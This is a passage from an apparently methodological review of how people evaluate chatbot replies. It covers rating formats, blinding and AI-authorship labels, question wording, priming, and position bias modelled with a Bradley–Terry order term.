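In both languages, choosing the best reply ranked the systems in the same order as when other raters scored conversations with them. The correlation with those scores was 0.98 for English and 0.99 for Chinese, compared with 0.84 and 0.77 for ranking replies to a single fixed context. Choosing the best reply was also faster. For 2,000 English replies, it took about 250 minutes, compared with 415 for ranking replies to fixed contexts and 530 for scoring conversations.

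Each of these correlations is based on only five systems, so they are less impressive than they look. Ma and colleagues treated human ratings as the gold standard, but the correlation between raters was only about 0.6. The comparison also included no human replies, which would be difficult to add because somebody would have to write a new one at every turn while the student waited.

Asking only for the best reply can also produce a misleading winner when some replies are alike. If 60 of 100 raters like friendly advice best and 40 like jokes best, Chatbot X's friendly advice beats the chutney joke by 60 votes to 40. If a second chatbot gives almost the same advice and the 60 votes split evenly, the joke wins with 40, although it would lose to either chatbot in a pair. A full ranking avoids this, because 60 raters would put the joke last.

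Raters can also see several replies at once and score each one. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested this on English-to-Japanese translations from nine machine systems and a professional translator. Raters saw one to four translations at a time, marked the errors in each and scored it from 0% to 100%.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Average gap between two raters' scores | Human translation's score | Its place out of ten |
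|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 75.5 | 5th |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 81.2 | Joint 4th |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 81.3 | 3rd |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 81.1 | 3rd |

Raters worked fastest and agreed most closely when they saw three translations at a time. They probably saved much of the time by reading the source text once instead of three times, and showing several candidate replies to a long conversation together should save time in the same way.

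The human translation's ranking matters more for comparisons with people. It scored 1.0 point below the machine system CommandA-MT when raters saw one translation at a time, but 3.2 points above it when they saw three together. Raters may have noticed the machine's errors more easily next to a good human translation. The change could also be due to chance, since these gaps are small compared with the usual disagreement between two raters. Either way, two papers that each used only one of these formats could have disagreed about whether the machine had overtaken the professional translator.

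Zouhar and colleagues also found that a translation scored about half a point lower on average when it appeared next to strong ones. This effect is small enough to ignore if the researcher mixes the systems at random. The choice of software also seems to matter little. In *Pearmut* (2026), ten annotators alternated between two rating programs, and they worked at a similar speed and marked a similar number of errors in both.

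### Continuous scales

On a five-point scale, a rater who thinks one reply is slightly better than another may have to give both a 4, whereas a continuous scale lets them record the difference. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared four rating formats using 50 Reddit conversations, each with replies from three chatbots and a person. For each format, a separate group of 40 crowdworkers judged how readable and coherent the replies were.

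In two of the formats, raters could give a chatbot's reply any score from 0 to 999, judging it against a human reply that already had a score. The human reply's score was always 100 in one format, and in the other a formula set it separately for each conversation. The table gives the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when all raters give each reply the same score.

| Format | Readability | Coherence |
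|---|---|---|
| Likert scale, 1 to 6 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Ranking from best to worst | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Any number, human reply set at 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Any number, human reply set by a formula | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Santhanam and Shaikh concluded that continuous scales gave more consistent ratings than Likert scales or ranking. The continuous format with the human reply fixed at 100 has a clear lead, although its readability figure is the only one in the table that missed their threshold for statistical significance. The other continuous format is barely ahead of ranking on coherence. The Likert scale did worse partly because some raters are stricter than others. On a version of the measure that ignores differences in strictness, its figures rise to 0.75 and 0.83, about the same as for ranking.

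The experiment can't show whether the continuous scale itself brought raters' scores closer together, because both continuous formats also gave raters a human reply already scored at 100. People who all start from the same number will give more similar scores. Raters using these formats may also have judged less carefully. Readability and coherence are different qualities. For example, "I like tomatoes. What do you do for a living?" is readable but hardly follows from the conversation. Scores for the two qualities had a correlation of only 0.1 on the Likert scale, but 0.79 and 0.77 in the continuous formats, as if raters had formed one overall impression and entered it twice. Santhanam and Shaikh suspected that the starting number had an effect and planned to test the scale without it.

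Explaining what scores mean seems to improve agreement between raters more than offering a finer scale does. Zouhar and colleagues replaced a 0-to-100 slider with steps of five points and described what each range of scores meant. The average gap between two raters' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4. They had also improved the instructions and added a tutorial, so the coarser steps may not account for all of the improvement.

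### Labelling the human reply as the benchmark

Santhanam and Shaikh's raters knew which reply was the standard. *RADE* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used the same approach on a larger scale to collect training data for an automatic evaluator. Its 40 annotators saw a conversation, the human reply with its score, and a chatbot's reply. They scored the chatbot's reply higher than the human one if it was better, lower if it was worse, and the same if there was no significant difference. At least three people judged each of about 10,000 conversations, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa (another measure that corrects for chance) between 0.53 and 0.55.

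Showing raters a human reply that already has a score gives them all the same starting point. This is useful for training data but much less suitable for testing whether a chatbot beats a person. The result depends on the human reply's initial score, and on a five-point scale no chatbot reply can beat a human reply that already has a 5. Shi and colleagues let annotators correct a human score they thought was wrong, but many people would hesitate to change a score they are shown. Showing the score can also lead raters to judge how similar a reply is to the human one instead of how good it is.

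Research on synthetic speech shows how large this effect can be. In a standard listening test called MUSHRA, people hear several versions of a sentence and score each from 0 to 100. They also hear a human recording labelled as the reference, and one of the versions they score is an unlabelled copy of it. Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues ran this test in Hindi and Tamil for *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024). They also had listeners compare each system with the human recording in pairs, without knowing which was which.

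| Language | Human recording, labelled test | Best system, labelled test | Best system against human, blind pairs (−3 to +3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.2 | 67.7 | −0.10 |
| Tamil | 85.2 | 71.4 | +0.24 |

In the labelled test, the best systems scored about 14 to 17 points below the human recording. In blind pairs, the best Hindi system did almost as well as the recording and the best Tamil system did slightly better. The two tests used different scales and different numbers of listeners, but that can hardly explain such a large change. Varadhan and colleagues call the problem reference-matching bias, meaning that listeners marked down good speech because its rhythm or intonation differed from the recording's. The standard rules make this worse by discarding listeners who too often score the hidden human copy below 90, which can exclude people who honestly prefer the machine's speech.

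One argument for labelling the reference is that raters need it to catch certain errors. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) points out that a speech system can produce high-quality audio with a wrong sound or in the wrong person's voice, and that listeners won't notice without the original. This argument is strong in speech and translation, where the output has to match an original. It is weaker in open-domain dialogue, where the human reply usually can't show whether another reply is true. The chutney joke, for example, contains no information about how long tomatoes take, so raters would need a source on growing tomatoes to catch a false statement about it.

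A human reply used as the standard for judging the others also can't be ranked itself, as *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) notes, whereas one hidden among the candidates can. Annual translation competitions have hidden human translations among the entries. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) report that the human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three they examined from 2024, where it placed second at best.

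### Blinding and "written by AI" labels

Hiding the human reply among the others only works if raters can't tell which one it is. Even with names removed and the order shuffled, the text itself can reveal its source. Raters in *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) sometimes recognised a translator despite the shuffling, for example from a habit of leaving foreign names untranslated. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), some participants suspected that polished, generic comments labelled as human came from AI, and that comments labelled as AI came from a person if they had typos or sounded emotional. By these standards, "ha, my dad planted his in July once" is obviously human. Ma and colleagues used rules to replace phrases that might identify a system, but no such rule could disguise the chutney joke without rewriting it.

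A rater's guess about who wrote a text matters because many people think less of a text when they believe a machine wrote it. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues measured this in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), a side-by-side test with 16,200 judgements. Crowdworkers chose between a human text and one by ChatGPT, Claude or Llama, in three kinds of writing. Some saw no labels, some correct labels, and some swapped labels.

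| Kind of text | Chose the human text, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased paragraphs | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive writing | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Correct labels raised the human text's share of preferences by 15 or 16 points, and swapped labels lowered it by 17 to 22, so the same text could win or lose by a wide margin depending on its label. Without labels, crowdworkers identified the human text no better than chance in two of the three tasks, and 57% of the time for summaries. Zhu and colleagues asked for this guess before asking which text the crowdworkers preferred, so guesses about the source may have influenced preferences even without labels.

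Labels have a weaker effect, and sometimes none, when people rate texts separately. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 participants rated the quality of personal advice at 3.91 on average when it had a human label and 3.60 when it had an AI label, although they rated the advice actually written by AI higher for understanding the other person's feelings. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect on ratings of short stories, which averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of persuasion research, reports that AI labels commonly make people more sceptical, but not in every study. Two contrasting labels on one screen probably draw more attention to the source than a single label does.

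These results are a strong reason to blind any side-by-side test, but imperfect blinding could still affect a close result. If a third of raters correctly identified the chatbot's reply and reacted as they would to a label, while the rest could not tell, a 16-point effect would lower the chatbot's score by about five points. That is as much as COSMO's lead over an even split in its comparison with DailyDialog. Telling raters not to guess may help a little. Asking them at the end who they think wrote each reply, and checking whether those who guessed correctly voted differently, is more informative.

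### Five methods and four chatbots

Smith and colleagues compared several of these formats using chatbots from Meta's BlenderBot family. The main one had 2.7 billion parameters and had been fine-tuned (trained further) on conversations collected for the purpose. They compared it with a model of the same size trained only on Reddit, a smaller version with 90 million parameters, and a version that differed from the main one only in its minimum reply length.

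Crowdworkers chatted with the bots for six messages each way, starting with "Hi!", or read finished conversations. They judged which bot they would prefer for a long conversation, which sounded more human and which was more interesting. To put all five methods on one scale, Smith and colleagues turned the scores for single chatbots into win rates by repeatedly sampling scores for two bots and counting how often the main bot scored higher. The ranges below cover the three questions.

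| What the rater did | Main bot against Reddit-only model | Main bot against small version |
|---|---|---|
| Chose between two replies at every turn | 85–93% | 49–55% |
| Chose between two conversations with people | 54–70% | 56–61% |
| Chose between two conversations that bots had with themselves | 61–66% | 55–57% |
| Judged each reply from one bot, yes or no | 60–64% | 52–59% |
| Rated one bot from 1 to 5 after the conversation | 70–73% | 60–66% |

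Choosing between replies at every turn was by far the best way to separate the fine-tuned model from the one trained only on Reddit. The Reddit-only model often wrote replies that made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that this is obvious to someone who is mid-chat and sees a better reply alongside, but easier to miss when reading a finished conversation. Part of the method's lead comes from excluding the first turn and counting conversations won. Counting every reply separately gives 71% to 81%, which is still as good as or better than the other methods.

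Ratings of whole conversations did slightly better at separating the large model from the small one, but this doesn't clearly make them the better method. Although Smith and colleagues expected the large model to be better, earlier research had found no significant difference between the two when people compared conversations that the bots had with themselves. A result near 50% might therefore be correct. The final 1-to-5 ratings also varied more than the other measures when the researchers repeated the analysis on separate portions of the data. No method was best on every comparison, and the side-by-side methods did best on the remaining one, between longer and shorter replies.

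The time each method takes doesn't settle which is best either. Choosing at every turn took 5.73 hours of crowdworkers' time for each pair of bots and each question, and choosing between whole conversations took 6.03. Rating a single bot took 4.39 hours, but that covered all three questions. Comparing two bots on all three would therefore take about 17 hours with choices at every turn and about 9 with single-bot ratings, though single-bot rating also collects fewer final ratings. Smith and colleagues have published the code for each method, so other teams can repeat the comparison with newer chatbots. The chatbots in the original test are far behind today's, and a sensitive method is more useful the closer two systems are in quality.

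### What one reply cannot show

A test based on one reply can favour the wrong chatbot. The large BlenderBot did very badly against the small one on the first turn, perhaps because it was less likely to return the greeting, but it did better on later turns. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, dropped two of six chatbots after a trial in which students had long conversations with them. Both chatbots wrote reasonable single replies, but the students rated their conversations at 1.9 and 1.1 out of 5. Ma and colleagues couldn't reproduce their full ranking from conversations of one or two turns, however many conversations they used.

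Judges who see only a single reply miss contradictions as well as repetition. Chatbot X might mention its allotment and later say it has never grown anything. In the 400 conversations that Finch and colleagues collected for their main study, about 5% of the bots' replies repeated something unnecessarily or contradicted what the bot or the user had said. In a conversation of 30 turns, the bot writes 15 replies. If each reply has a 5% chance of such a problem, independent of the others, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

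One score for a whole conversation can also miss these problems. Smith and colleagues found that the final rating depended more on the last few replies than on the early ones, so a contradiction near the start may barely affect it.

Finch and colleagues proposed ABC-Eval, a method that records particular behaviours instead of preferences. It has 16 yes-or-no labels for behaviours such as ignoring the user, showing empathy, contradicting something the bot said earlier or getting a fact wrong. Annotators practised on three example conversations for each task, had their mistakes explained, and then labelled every reply from the bot. Other annotators judged the same conversations with 1-to-5 ratings and side-by-side choices.

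People agreed more closely on most of the labels than on the ratings or choices, and the labels revealed more differences between the chatbots. With the same number of conversations per bot, the self-contradiction label showed significant differences in five of the six possible pairs of the four chatbots, while asking which of two conversations was more consistent showed a difference in only one. But labeling takes about 15 minutes per conversation, compared with about 4 for side-by-side choices and 3 for ratings of the whole conversation, and the labels don't show which chatbot is best overall. Finch and colleagues therefore recommend a 1-to-5 rating for overall quality, with labels for whatever else the researcher wants to know.

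Their results for factual errors show why preference alone isn't enough. Labels for factual errors differed significantly between all six pairs of chatbots, but they poorly predicted how highly the students who had chatted with the bots rated the conversations. Labels for failures of common sense were among the best predictors. A gardener would probably see three-week tomatoes as a failure of common sense and mark chatbot X down.

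## Instructions and question wording

Raters who see the same allotment replies in the same format can still pick different winners, depending on the question. They would probably choose chatbot X's reply if asked which they would rather receive, and the chutney joke if asked which sounds more human. Either reply could win if the question is "Which is more specific?", because chatbot X mentions July and asks about varieties, while the joke is about one particular family's tomatoes.

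### The usual questions

Most researchers choose from a small set of questions. In the table below, the first three are from Smith and colleagues. The relevance question is from a 2025 competition for automatic evaluation methods, described in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) used the last two to test Google's Meena, but the table shows the wording Google gave raters for a later chatbot, *LaMDA* (2022).

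| Quality | Wording | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?" | Why the rater prefers it |
| Humanness | "Which next response from your partner sounds more human?" | Whether anyone would want the reply |
| Interestingness | "which would you say is more interesting?" | Whether it suits what the other person said |
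| Relevance | "Responses address the given context or query well" | Whether it is kind or interesting |
| Sensibleness | "Does the response make sense?" | Whether it adds anything |
| Specificity | "Is the response specific?" | Whether it is pleasant or useful |

None of these questions is about truth. Sensibleness comes closest, because Google told raters to answer no if anything seemed "factually wrong". But raters also had to answer no if a reply was confusing, illogical or out of context, so a low score doesn't show which fault they found. A reply may also score high only because raters didn't notice a mistake.

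The newer questionnaire from the 2025 competition has the same gap. Students chatted with systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and rated them on ten qualities, including whether each "seems trustworthy" and "seems skilled". These questions measure impressions, and a chatbot can easily seem trustworthy while giving wrong answers.

### Meena's two questions

Adiwardana and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether replies were specific as well as sensible, because a chatbot can make sense while saying almost nothing. To show this, they built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers rated 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for a version of DialoGPT without the reranking that had helped it beat human replies. But they rated none of GenericBot's replies specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. The average of the two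 scores was 51% for DialoGPT and 35% for GenericBot.

A reply can be rated both sensible and specific and still be unwelcome. For example, Meena responded to "You must have read a lot of books" with "Reading's for nerds", which counted as both.

People also don't try to be specific all the time. Crowdworkers judged that 97% of the human turns made sense. People's average score for sense and specificity was 86%, so only about 75% of their turns were specific. A chatbot could therefore outscore people by being specific at every turn, even when a friend would just say "oh no".

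### COSMO against ChatGPT

Kim and colleagues also compared COSMO with the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. They took 100 conversations from the GPT-3.5-generated collection that COSMO was trained on, and had three crowdworkers compare the two models' replies to each. The crowdworkers answered four questions on one page.

| Question | ChatGPT | COSMO |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more natural? | 39% | 61% |
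| Which is more consistent? | 49% | 51% |
| Which is more specific? | 70% | 30% |
| Which do you like more overall? | 50% | 50% |

ChatGPT easily beat the human replies on specificity but clearly lost to them on naturalness, and both differences are statistically significant. On overall preference, the two were level. If a paper reported only one of these measures, its conclusion would depend on which one.

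Kim and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's training to give helpful, informative answers made it more specific but less natural in social conversation. The question wording may also have contributed. In the Meena evaluation, a specific reply was one that wouldn't fit dozens of other conversations. Kim and colleagues didn't define "specific" on the rating page, so some crowdworkers may have taken it to mean "detailed", which would favour ChatGPT. The choice of conversations probably favoured COSMO, but that can't explain why the result changed so much between questions about the same replies.

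*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) reports a similar split in users' ratings of two older models. After live chats, users found TextDavinci more fluent, sensible, human and interesting, but found Davinci's replies more specific to what the users had said. They were about equally inclined to keep talking to either model.

### When the question makes little difference

Changing the question had much less effect in Smith and colleagues' turn-by-turn test. These are the main BlenderBot's win rates against the three other versions, counting every reply separately:

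| Opponent | Preferred | More human | More interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bot with no minimum reply length | 63% | 63% | 68% |
| Small version | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| Reddit-only model | 80% | 81% | 71% |

Only the last row has a difference of more than five points, and even there the main bot won on all three questions. Smith and colleagues say the questions may have given similar results because raters did not distinguish clearly between them, or because a bot that does well on one quality tends to do well on the others.

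The second reason fits the Reddit-only model well. Its replies often made little sense, and a nonsensical reply is unlikely to seem more human, more interesting or preferable. COSMO and ChatGPT were both competent and differed mainly in style, so the choice of question could affect the result much more.

The number of questions on the screen may also matter. In the turn-by-turn test, Smith and colleagues' raters answered one question, whereas Kim and colleagues' raters answered four. When Smith and colleagues had people judge a single bot, with all three questions side by side, the answers to those questions differed more. Raters found 70% of the main bot's replies engaging and 70% human-like, but only 44% interesting. For the version with no minimum reply length, they found 71% engaging but only 35% interesting.

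Smith and colleagues think seeing the questions together helped raters tell them apart. It could also have encouraged raters to give different answers, since people tend to assume a researcher wouldn't ask the same thing three times.

Still, raters can distinguish between questions when they see only one. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) had crowdworkers compare whole conversations from the Wizard of Wikipedia task, with one question per comparison. A chatbot that used Wikipedia beat human wizards 38% of the time when the question was who raters would prefer to talk to, and 53% of the time when it was who was more knowledgeable. Smith and colleagues probably got their result more because the systems had similar strengths and weaknesses than because raters confused the questions.

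### Sounding human and being better

For the chatbots of 2020, judgments of whether a reply sounded human were hard to separate from judgments of its quality. Adiwardana and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether replies from several chatbots and from people looked like something a human might write. Their answers correlated almost perfectly with the average of sensibleness and specificity (R² = 0.96). Many of the chatbots' replies were vague or made no sense, so a chatbot could sound more human by making more sense.

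That connection is much weaker for recent models. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the full results of UC San Diego's Turing tests with GPT-4.5. The 284 participants were students and online workers. They sometimes played the judge and sometimes the human, in games that lasted up to five minutes.

When told to play a character, GPT-4.5 passed for the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% without one. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 56% with the character and 38% without. The character was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who usually wrote fewer than five words, left out full stops and apostrophes, and did not know much about the world. Writing this way helps a model seem human in an online chat, but it would be a poor way to improve a reply to someone who needs help with their tomato plants.

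The judges' reasons were mostly unrelated to how helpful or knowledgeable a reply was. They cited the style of the language in 27% of cases and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Judges tended to be more accurate when they decided someone was human because of a gap in that person's knowledge. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, won 23% of its games. Some judges took it for a human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

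Ignorance and rudeness can therefore help a reply when judges are asked which one sounds more human, even though few people want chatbots to be more ignorant or rude. Jones and Bergen didn't ask which partner the judges preferred, so their results can't show how often judges would prefer the one they thought less human. But the results are a strong reason not to assume that the reply judged more human is the better one.

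What raters know about the test also affects what they look for. Adiwardana and colleagues told participants in advance that they would be chatting with an experimental chatbot, so that they would judge its replies instead of trying to detect whether it was a machine. If raters know that one of two replies may be human, some will probably try to work out which, even when they are only asked which they prefer.

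### Choosing a wording by agreement

There are many ways to ask about the same quality. Li and colleagues tested 13 wordings and kept the ones that produced the most agreement. For each of two tasks, they paired a human speaker's conversation with one from a weak, repetitive chatbot, so that the human ought to win. About 20 crowdworkers answered each version of the question. For some of the wordings, the table gives the share who chose the more popular answer.

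| Wording | Agreement |
|---|---|
| "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" | 87.5% |
| "Which speaker is more engaging to talk to?" | 82.5% |
| Which is more interesting, if one speaker is interesting and one is boring? (shortened) | 86.7% |
| "Who would you rather talk to for fun?" | 70.8% |
| "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" | 69.6% |
| "Which speaker sounds more human?" | 76.9% |
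| Which is human, if one speaker is human and one is a bot? (shortened) | 71.4% |

With only 20 votes, the gap between 69.6% and 86.7% is three or four people, which could easily be chance. Each wording was also tested on only one pair of conversations, and a different pair might have produced a different winner.

A more basic objection is that people can agree on an answer without answering the question the researcher had in mind. People would almost always agree on "Which reply is longer?", but their answers would be useless as a measure of quality. In Li and colleagues' test, one chatbot's repetition may have driven the answers to every question. Under one wording, all the crowdworkers agreed on which speaker was more knowledgeable, but they may just have noticed which one kept repeating itself.

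Li and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement doesn't guarantee that crowdworkers understand a question as intended. They argue that it makes a shared understanding more likely, but that the researcher must still check that the question measures the right thing. Agreement is therefore a reasonable way to choose between two wordings that both seem valid, but a poor way to choose which quality to measure, because people may disagree about who is more fun to talk to simply because they enjoy different things.

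After several rounds of pilot studies, Adiwardana and colleagues settled on asking whether Meena's replies were sensible and specific, partly because more subjective questions led to less agreement among raters. Even so, the five crowdworkers who judged each reply agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Google later added interestingness for LaMDA because a reply could be sensible and specific without being good, as in its example of advice to throw a ball "by first picking it up and then throwing it".

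*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced BlenderBot, uses two of Li and colleagues' wordings unchanged because they had already been optimised for agreement. Smith and colleagues adapted three of the wordings for choosing between single replies. Li and colleagues measured agreement on whole conversations, however, where repetition is much easier to see, so their figures may not apply to a test like the allotment item.

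### The order of the questions

Answering one question can affect the answer to the next. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had two groups of crowdworkers give overall scores from 1 to 5 to the same summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The first group checked each text for a list of errors, such as repetition, irrelevance and factual mistakes, before scoring it. The second group gave only an overall score, using whatever criteria they thought important. For almost every type of error, the first group's scores followed the errors more closely. Hosking and colleagues call this a priming effect, meaning that the checklist influenced what raters paid attention to afterwards.

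Priming is a plausible explanation, but it may not account for the whole difference, because the error labels all came from the first group. Someone who has just marked a text as repetitive, rightly or wrongly, will probably lower its overall score, while someone in the other group may never have thought it repetitive. This would make the first group's scores match the labels more closely even if the checklist had no effect on what that group valued. A cleaner test would compare both groups' scores with error labels from a third group.

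If priming occurs, it could have affected COSMO's draw with ChatGPT. Crowdworkers in that test gave their overall preference after judging naturalness, consistency and specificity. ChatGPT's average share on those three questions was 53%, close to its 50% overall. The raters may have been adding up their earlier answers, and different questions, perhaps about warmth or usefulness, might have produced a different overall result.

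To learn which reply people would naturally prefer, researchers should ask that question before showing raters a checklist of faults, or ask a separate group. Putting the checklist first makes sense when raters are meant to take those faults into account, but the result is then a judgement against the list and shouldn't count as a spontaneous preference.

### Definitions and examples

Google's instructions for LaMDA raters are unusually detailed. They explain that "That's nice" is not a specific reply to "I love tennis", because it would suit dozens of other conversations, but that a reply about Roger Federer is specific. Raters had to answer no for any of the three qualities they were unsure about. This rule makes ratings more uniform but lowers the scores of systems that write many borderline replies.

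Google also told raters to assume that the two speakers had never talked before the conversation shown. For the allotment item, this would count against the chutney joke, because a remark about "my dad" is natural between friends who know each other's families but a little odd from a stranger. The instruction is fair to a chatbot, which knows nothing about the earlier friendship, but it means that raters judge the human reply in a different situation from the one in which it was written.

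To measure human performance, Google also had crowdworkers write replies. It told them to be sensible, specific and interesting, and to look things up if necessary. The crowdworkers therefore knew what the raters would value.

Clear definitions should help raters agree, as Zouhar and colleagues' work on translation suggested. Examples can also mislead raters. The Federer reply is enthusiastic as well as specific, so a rater could learn from it to reward enthusiasm.

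Definitions also need to match when a researcher compares two sets of ratings. In the 2025 competition, students rated whether a chatbot "seems skilled", while the organisers told their baseline judge, a language model, that skill meant providing accurate and relevant information. Across 120 conversations, the model's skill ratings had a correlation of −0.10 with the students', compared with 0.38 for overall quality. The model's definition of "talent" was almost the same, and the correlation for talent was 0.10. With such different wording, even a perfect judge of accuracy might not have matched the students' impressions. The mismatch can't be the only problem, though, because Mendonça and colleagues report that both competing teams also had negative correlations for skill.

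### Looking things up and resolving conflicts

Researchers also have to decide whether raters may check facts. Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers who looked for errors to use Wikipedia or Google, and paid them 60p for each pair of texts, twice what they paid those who only gave overall scores. Even so, agreement was lowest for factual errors, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.94 for refusals to answer. Kim and colleagues instead told raters to "trust your instincts". This is quicker and closer to how people react to a message from a friend, but raters who follow it are unlikely to look up facts.

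When two qualities conflict, raters need to know which matters more. Google handled this for LaMDA by putting the questions in order. A reply that didn't make sense automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting, and one that wasn't specific couldn't count as interesting. Chatbot X's reply would fail all three questions if raters noticed the mistake about tomatoes, but might pass them all if they didn't.

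Hosking and colleagues told the raters who checked for errors to judge each fault separately, so that a correct but irrelevant text would be marked down for relevance but not for factual accuracy. The raters found this difficult, and marked texts that answered the wrong request as less factual as well as less relevant.

Neither approach settles how to weigh the faults in an overall preference. The group that gave only overall scores had to imagine being the user and decide how happy they would be with each text. Raters with that instruction could reasonably disagree about how much chatbot X's mistake matters. If the researcher wants a serious factual mistake to outweigh friendliness, the instructions must state that rule and give raters permission and enough time to check facts.

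## Position and order effects

When two replies appear side by side, some raters may favour one side whatever is on it, which is called position bias. Raters may also judge a reply against something they have already seen, such as another reply with a score attached, which is called anchoring. When they judge a whole conversation, they may give the last few turns too much weight, which is a recency effect. Researchers can deal with position bias by varying the order of the replies, but this does little about anchoring. They can't deal with recency effects in the same way, because the turns of a conversation can't be reordered.

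### Adding order to the Bradley–Terry model

The basic Bradley–Terry model ignores order. Sports statisticians face the same problem with home advantage, and in chess, where White moves first. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, sets out a solution that Davidson and Beaver published in 1977. It adds a fixed amount to the strength gap for the player with the advantage. If d is the advantage of coming first, then

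P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + d))) when raters see A first

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b − d))) when raters see B first

Like the strengths, d is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. It is positive when raters favour the first reply and negative when they favour the second.

Suppose that A and B are equally good and d is 0.2. Then exp(−0.2) is about 0.82, and 1/1.82 is about 0.55, so A wins 55% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. If each system comes first in half the items, A's overall win rate is 50%. If A comes first in 70% of the items, its win rate is 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 45%, or 52%. If A always comes first, its win rate is 55%, as big a win as COSMO's over the DailyDialog replies.

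The same order term matters less when one reply is clearly better. If A is stronger by 2, it wins 88% of the time without any order effect. With d at 0.2, it wins 90% when first and 86% when second, a difference of 4 points instead of the 10 for equally strong replies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 67.5% of the time when comparing GPT-3.5 with the closely matched Claude-V1, and 98.8% of the time when comparing it with the much weaker LLaMA-13B. A good chatbot's replies are often close in quality to a human's, so order could easily affect those comparisons.

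Researchers can estimate the order effect, d, by counting votes separately for each order. Suppose chatbot X beats the human reply 60% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, which is 0.41 and 0 in log-odds. The strength gap is the midpoint of these two values, 0.20, and d is half the distance between them, also 0.20. Without the order effect, the chatbot would win about 55% of the time. For larger tests, software such as the package in *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) estimates d together with all the strengths. Both methods require a record of the order in which each rater saw the replies.

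A model with a single order term d gives order the same effect in every pair, but the effect may vary. In 11,802 chess games that ended in a win, Glickman found weak evidence that White's advantage grows with the strength of the players. If the order effect for replies also changes with their quality, an order term estimated from a test of weak chatbots won't suit a test of good ones.

### Randomising, counterbalancing and showing both orders

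The simplest precaution is to choose the order at random for each item, and recent tests with human raters do this. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 students compared an AI answer with a real answer from a discussion platform, in random order and without knowing which was which. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had 12 students and researchers compare replies containing advertisements. It randomised the left-right order and shuffled the items so that the same advertised product never appeared twice in a row.

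Randomising the order favours neither system on average, but one may still come first more often in a particular test. With 20 items and one coin toss for each, there is about a 12% chance that one system will come first at least 14 times (70%, as in the example above). With 200 items, each system will usually come first between 43% and 57% of the time. If d is 0.2, an imbalance of that size changes the result by less than one point.

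Exact counterbalancing removes this element of chance by putting each system first in exactly half the items. Researchers should still choose at random which half, or system A might come first on all the questions that are easy for it. Balancing the order separately for each rater also helps, because someone who nearly always picks the left-hand reply could otherwise happen to see A on the left most of the time.

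Neither method shows whether order changed the verdict on a particular pair. Researchers have to show the pair in both orders to find out, which doubles the number of judgements. A rater who picks the left-hand reply both times has chosen a different reply each time. This doesn't prove that they favour the left, because a rater choosing at random would pick the same side twice half the time. Researchers can get evidence of position bias by comparing how often raters pick the left twice with how often they pick the right twice.

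Balancing the orders also doesn't recover the information lost when raters vote by position. Suppose position decides 40% of the pairs, and A wins 80% of the rest. Over both orders, A gets half of the first group and 80% of the second, so its win rate is 68%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) calls this compression towards 50%. The compression is negligible for a mild bias like d = 0.2 but can hide much of a real difference when the bias is strong.

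Someone who sees the same pair in both orders may remember it. They might repeat their first answer to be consistent, or notice a mistake they missed the first time. Leaving several days between the two showings should help, although an unusual reply is hard to forget. Showing the two orders to different people avoids this problem, but two people often disagree even when they see the same order. Researchers can then estimate the average effect of order over many pairs, but they can't tell which individual verdicts it changed.

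### The evidence on human raters

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had people compare answers to 40 general questions. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of each answer, some of them short or with deliberate mistakes. Every pair of versions appeared in both orders, giving 5,280 comparisons. The 377 crowdworkers made an average of 14 judgements each, and 20 people with at least a master's degree, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 comparisons.

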